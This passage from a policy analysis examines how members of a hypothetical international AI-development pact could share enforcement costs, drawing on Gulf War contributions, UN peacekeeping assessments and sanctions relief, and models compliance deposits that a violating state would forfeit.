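| Japan | $9.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Germany | $5.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $6.5 billion |
| United Arab Emirates | $3.9 billion | $0.2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| South Korea and others | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
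| All payers | $48.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $53.7 billion |

The three Gulf monarchies supplied over two-thirds of the total. They had oil revenue, and Iraq had either occupied them or might attack them next. Japan and Germany, whose constitutions were then widely thought to rule out sending troops, paid instead.

The allies' contributions left the United States to pay $7.3 billion, according to MEES's *Allied Contributions to the US War Effort Total $53.7bn* (1992). On that count the allies covered about 88% of the cost, but the count included only the incremental cost, not what the United States would have spent anyway on the same soldiers and ships. Conahan (1991), in *Cost of Operation Desert Shield and Desert Storm and Allied Contributions*, told Congress that the total cost could exceed $100 billion, of which the pledges covered about half.

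Incremental cost is the fairer basis, since allies shouldn't have to pay for a military that the United States already had, but it was hard to measure. Military units recorded their total spending without subtracting normal costs, and GAO could not confirm exactly how the Defense Department had used the contributions. In 1991 GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* found that cash pledges were about $800 million above the official estimate of what the war required, and that this estimate was too high. By May 1992 GAO had concluded that contributions would not fully cover the incremental costs.

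The governments also disagreed about what they had promised. American officials thought Japan had pledged $9 billion to the United States, but Japan said the money was for the whole coalition. A fall in the yen reduced the pledge's dollar value. Germany offered ammunition worth over $200 million that the United States no longer wanted after the war ended, and the Defense Department counted the German pledge as fulfilled. About 70% of the value assigned to goods and services came from American estimates. An AI agreement could avoid such arguments by specifying the currency, the recipient and the method of valuation before anyone needed the money.

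Congress put the cash in a special account at the US Treasury, and the Defense Department could spend it only with congressional approval. The allies therefore trusted the American government to manage the money as well as run the war. B would be very unlikely to accept that arrangement if A were leading the response to an AI violation.

### Charging the leading states more

The UN divides peacekeeping costs in advance, using a scale under which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay more. In the resolution that sets out this scale, the General Assembly refers to their "special responsibilities" for peace and security. Each country's rate is based on its share of the regular UN budget. Poorer countries and a few others receive discounts of 7.5% to 90%, and the permanent members pay the difference in proportion to their own shares.

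In 2026 the five permanent members of the Security Council pay 51.95% of the United Nations' regular budget. Discounts for other countries add about 9.77 percentage points to the five's share of peacekeeping costs, bringing it to 61.72%, so each pays 1.188 times its regular rate. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024), this raises the American share from 22% to 26.14% and the Chinese share from 20.00% to 23.77%. India, which receives an 80% discount, pays 0.22% instead of 1.11%.

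A good argument for the surcharge is that each permanent member can veto a peacekeeping mission, so the countries with the most control pay the most. But the UN does not use this scale for wars it authorises. When the Security Council authorised force against Iraq in 1990, it left the funding to the governments that fought.

The surcharge also makes missions dependent on a few payers. In 1994 the US Congress capped the American share at 25%. For years it raised the cap temporarily or covered the shortfall with leftover money from old missions, but it stopped in 2017. The Congressional Research Service (2021) attributes about $920 million of arrears from 2017 to 2020 to this shortfall.

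The debt had grown to $2.95 billion by the end of September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The cap can explain only part of this. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the current peacekeeping budget at $5.1 billion, so the gap between 26.14% and 25% comes to about $58 million a year. The Trump administration has also delayed or halted payments. China pays late too and owed $870 million at the end of April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026).

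Because of the funding shortage, UN officials told reporters in October 2025 that they would have to send home about a quarter of their peacekeepers, or 13,000 to 14,000 troops and police, The Japan Times reported. A year later unpaid dues had reached $4.1 billion, and two countries owed about 88% of that, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

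### When sanctions hurt bystanders

Sanctions also harm countries that had no part in the violation. If Security Council measures against one state cause special economic problems for another, Article 50 of the UN Charter gives the second state "the right to consult the Security Council with regard to a solution". The article doesn't require the Council to pay anything.

When the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq in 1990, 21 countries invoked Article 50 of the UN Charter and put their combined losses at more than $30 billion. Jordan, for example, had relied on Iraqi oil and trade. The Council's sanctions committee examined their requests and appealed to other governments to help.

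The larger sums came through a separate group set up by the US president, whose members chose which states to support. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991) reports that the European Commission and 24 countries promised about $16.2 billion to states affected by the crisis and had paid $10.6 billion, or 65%, by October 1991. By mid-December, allies had delivered 94% of what they had promised the United States. The two kinds of aid differ, and economic projects often take longer to fund. Still, a state that bears the cost of sanctions imposed by others should probably not count on receiving all the voluntary aid it is promised.

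Requests under Article 50 became rare after the Council moved towards sanctions on named people and companies, which do less damage to neighbouring countries. Controls on AI chips would also be fairly narrow, but a few suppliers would lose a lot. Suppose one of the thirty sells $2 billion of chip-making equipment a year to a country under sanctions, at a profit of 30%. It would lose $600 million a year in profit, and the pact could promise to replace two-thirds of that, or $400 million. Leaving it with part of the loss would discourage exaggerated claims.

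### Dividing a $10 billion response

Suppose a country outside the example pact starts a prohibited training project, and the members' response costs $10 billion. A spends $8 billion of this, B $1.5 billion and the thirty $0.5 billion. They could leave these costs where they fall, divide them by declared compute, or copy the peacekeeping scale. For the last option, A and B start with the 22% and 20% used earlier, the thirty receive an 80% discount on their 58%, and A and B absorb the difference:

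| Rule | A pays | B pays | The thirty pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stay where they fall | $8.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| By declared compute | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Peacekeeping scale | $4.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The peacekeeping scale would suit A best, but B would pay nearly three times what its own actions cost. B might agree to the scale if the response also required B's approval, since B could then refuse and save $4.2 billion. If the costs were divided by compute instead, B would pay less and A would still get $2 billion back. The members would also need to limit the total cost, because a government that pays only 60% of its costs has less reason to choose the cheapest response.

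None of these rules works well if B is the violator. B wouldn't pay for sanctions against itself, so A and the thirty would have to divide its share among themselves.

### Deposits that a violator loses

A compliance deposit is money that a country hands over when it joins and loses if it breaks the agreement. It is separate from the $1 billion settlement deposit described earlier, which covers only missed deliveries of compute. To deter a violation, the loss the country expects has to exceed what it would gain:

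p × D > g

To deter a violation, the deposit D has to exceed g/p, where g is the gain from the violation and p is the chance that inspectors detect it and the country then forfeits its money. If g is $20 billion and p is 0.8, the deposit has to exceed $25 billion. The formula assumes that the country keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. If inspectors could undo part of the gain, a smaller deposit would be enough.

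The country still owns the money and can earn interest on it, so its real cost is much lower than $25 billion. If it pays one percentage point more to borrow than the deposit earns, the figures for a $20 billion gain are:

| Chance of detection and forfeiture | Smallest deposit that deters | Cost to the country per year |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | $62.5 billion | $625 million |
| 50% | $40 billion | $400 million |
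| 80% | $25 billion | $250 million |
| 90% | $22.2 billion | $222 million |

The first row uses the chance of timely discovery at the start of Gan's modelled pause. Raising that chance to 90% would save each depositor about $400 million a year. If A and B both paid deposits, they could more than double the verification body's $500 million budget and still save money.

Deposits can also stop members from leaving a shared task to others. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose a game with two stages. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit. If everyone pays, the players choose whether to contribute to the shared task, and those who contribute their share get their deposits back. If anyone refuses to pay, the others get their deposits back and the players carry on without the scheme.

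Suppose five countries can each spend 10 on enforcement, and every unit spent is worth 0.4 to each of the five. If all contribute, each receives 20 for its 10 and gains 10. A country that contributes nothing while the others pay gains 16, which is 6 more than if it had contributed. Without deposits, all five have this incentive and nobody contributes. If a country loses a deposit of 7 by not contributing, its gain falls from 16 to 9, so it does better to contribute and gain 10.

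If a country refuses to pay the deposit, the scheme collapses and the country gains nothing. Gerber and Wichardt show that paying the deposit and contributing in full is then a stable outcome, even without an authority to prosecute free riders afterwards. But if two of the five countries with serious AI programmes expect each other to refuse, neither can save the scheme by paying alone. Requiring everyone to take part would also let one hostile government block a pact of 32 countries. The members could require deposits only from A, B and those five, but the other countries could then benefit without paying.

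Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested refundable deposits in a laboratory experiment published in 2013. Participants chose whether to commit to an agreement and then whether to honour it, and the deposits increased cooperation. This is encouraging evidence that people respond to the incentive. However, experimenters can see every contribution and hold the money themselves, so such a test provides little evidence of how deposits would work if violations were hidden or players distrusted the custodian.

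### Who holds the money and who decides

A would not leave $25 billion in B's central bank. A bank in a third country is safer, but that country's government could freeze the money in an unrelated dispute. The members could spread each deposit among four or five countries, so no single government could seize most of it. Each bank would need standing instructions to pay when a named panel ruled that a country had cheated.

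The choice of judge affects p. If inspectors detect 90% of violations and the panel orders forfeiture in 90% of those cases, p is 0.81. If the accused country can veto the decision, as it could on a two-member council that acts by consensus, p is zero and a deposit of any size fails to deter violations. B should not judge A either, especially if B would receive the money.

A country that complies could still lose its deposit through a wrongful ruling. If the deposit is $25 billion and the chance of such a ruling is 2% a year, the expected loss is $500 million a year, as much as the whole verification body costs. The panel could demand stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real violations. Smaller penalties for smaller breaches would also reduce this expected loss. A country might lose $50 million for declaring chips late, $1 billion for blocking an inspection, and the full deposit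 only for a prohibited training run.

Poorer members could not afford large deposits, but they could forfeit future compute instead. An average member of the thirty expects $670 million of access over ten years. If p is 0.8, the threat of losing that access would deter a violation worth up to $536 million. The deterrent weakens as the pact nears its end, but the members could slow the decline by holding back some of the early compute.

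### If cheating could bring decisive power

The formula requires an impractically large deposit to deter the violation the pact is meant to prevent. Suppose, as before, that a safe win in the race to superintelligence is worth $10 trillion and a secret project would raise a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Then g is $2 trillion and the deposit has to exceed $2.5 trillion, roughly three-quarters of China's foreign exchange reserves and more than any government would hand to foreign banks.

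An even larger deposit might not help. A country that gained decisive power could demand its money back, or it might no longer care about money. So p has to count only the cases in which the other parties discover the project and act before it succeeds. A government that expects to succeed quickly may treat p as almost zero.

Taking away hardware is more useful here, because a country that loses its chips also loses the means to finish the project. Under Plan A, each side could disable data centres that the other built after the deal. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would require a country that withdraws to help neutralise its large clusters over 12 months, and would still allow action against it if it then raced to build superintelligence. These measures depend on access or force, so the states able to carry them out would again pay most of the cost. Deposits can deter smaller breaches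 that might otherwise use up those states' time and money.

### Making the violator pay

International law requires a state to repair the damage it causes by breaking its obligations, but the money can be hard to collect. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation for supporting an armed rebellion and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 without receiving any compensation from the case. Uganda, by contrast, began paying the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022 after the same court ordered it to pay $325 million for its conduct in a war. In both cases payment depended on the losing state's willingness, so a state that broke an AI agreement could also refuse to pay.

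Billing a violator raises no money until someone else controls its assets. Iraq paid for inspections and war claims because the money for its oil went to the UN first. Even control of the assets may not be enough. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but they disagreed about whether they could lawfully take the reserves themselves. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and repay the loans from the profits on the frozen assets. In December 2025 EU leaders failed to agree on a loan backed by the reserves, and decided that the EU would borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

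A compliance deposit removes much of this legal doubt, because the owner has agreed in advance to lose it if it breaks the agreement. Forfeited money could first repay members' incremental costs and then compensate countries hurt by sanctions. A $25 billion deposit would cover the $10 billion response in the earlier example, with $15 billion left.

If a violator never paid a deposit, members could put a tariff on its exports. A 10% tariff on $50 billion of imports would raise up to $5 billion a year, though buyers in member countries would probably pay part of it through higher prices. The tariff would raise less as trade fell, and nothing if members banned the imports completely.
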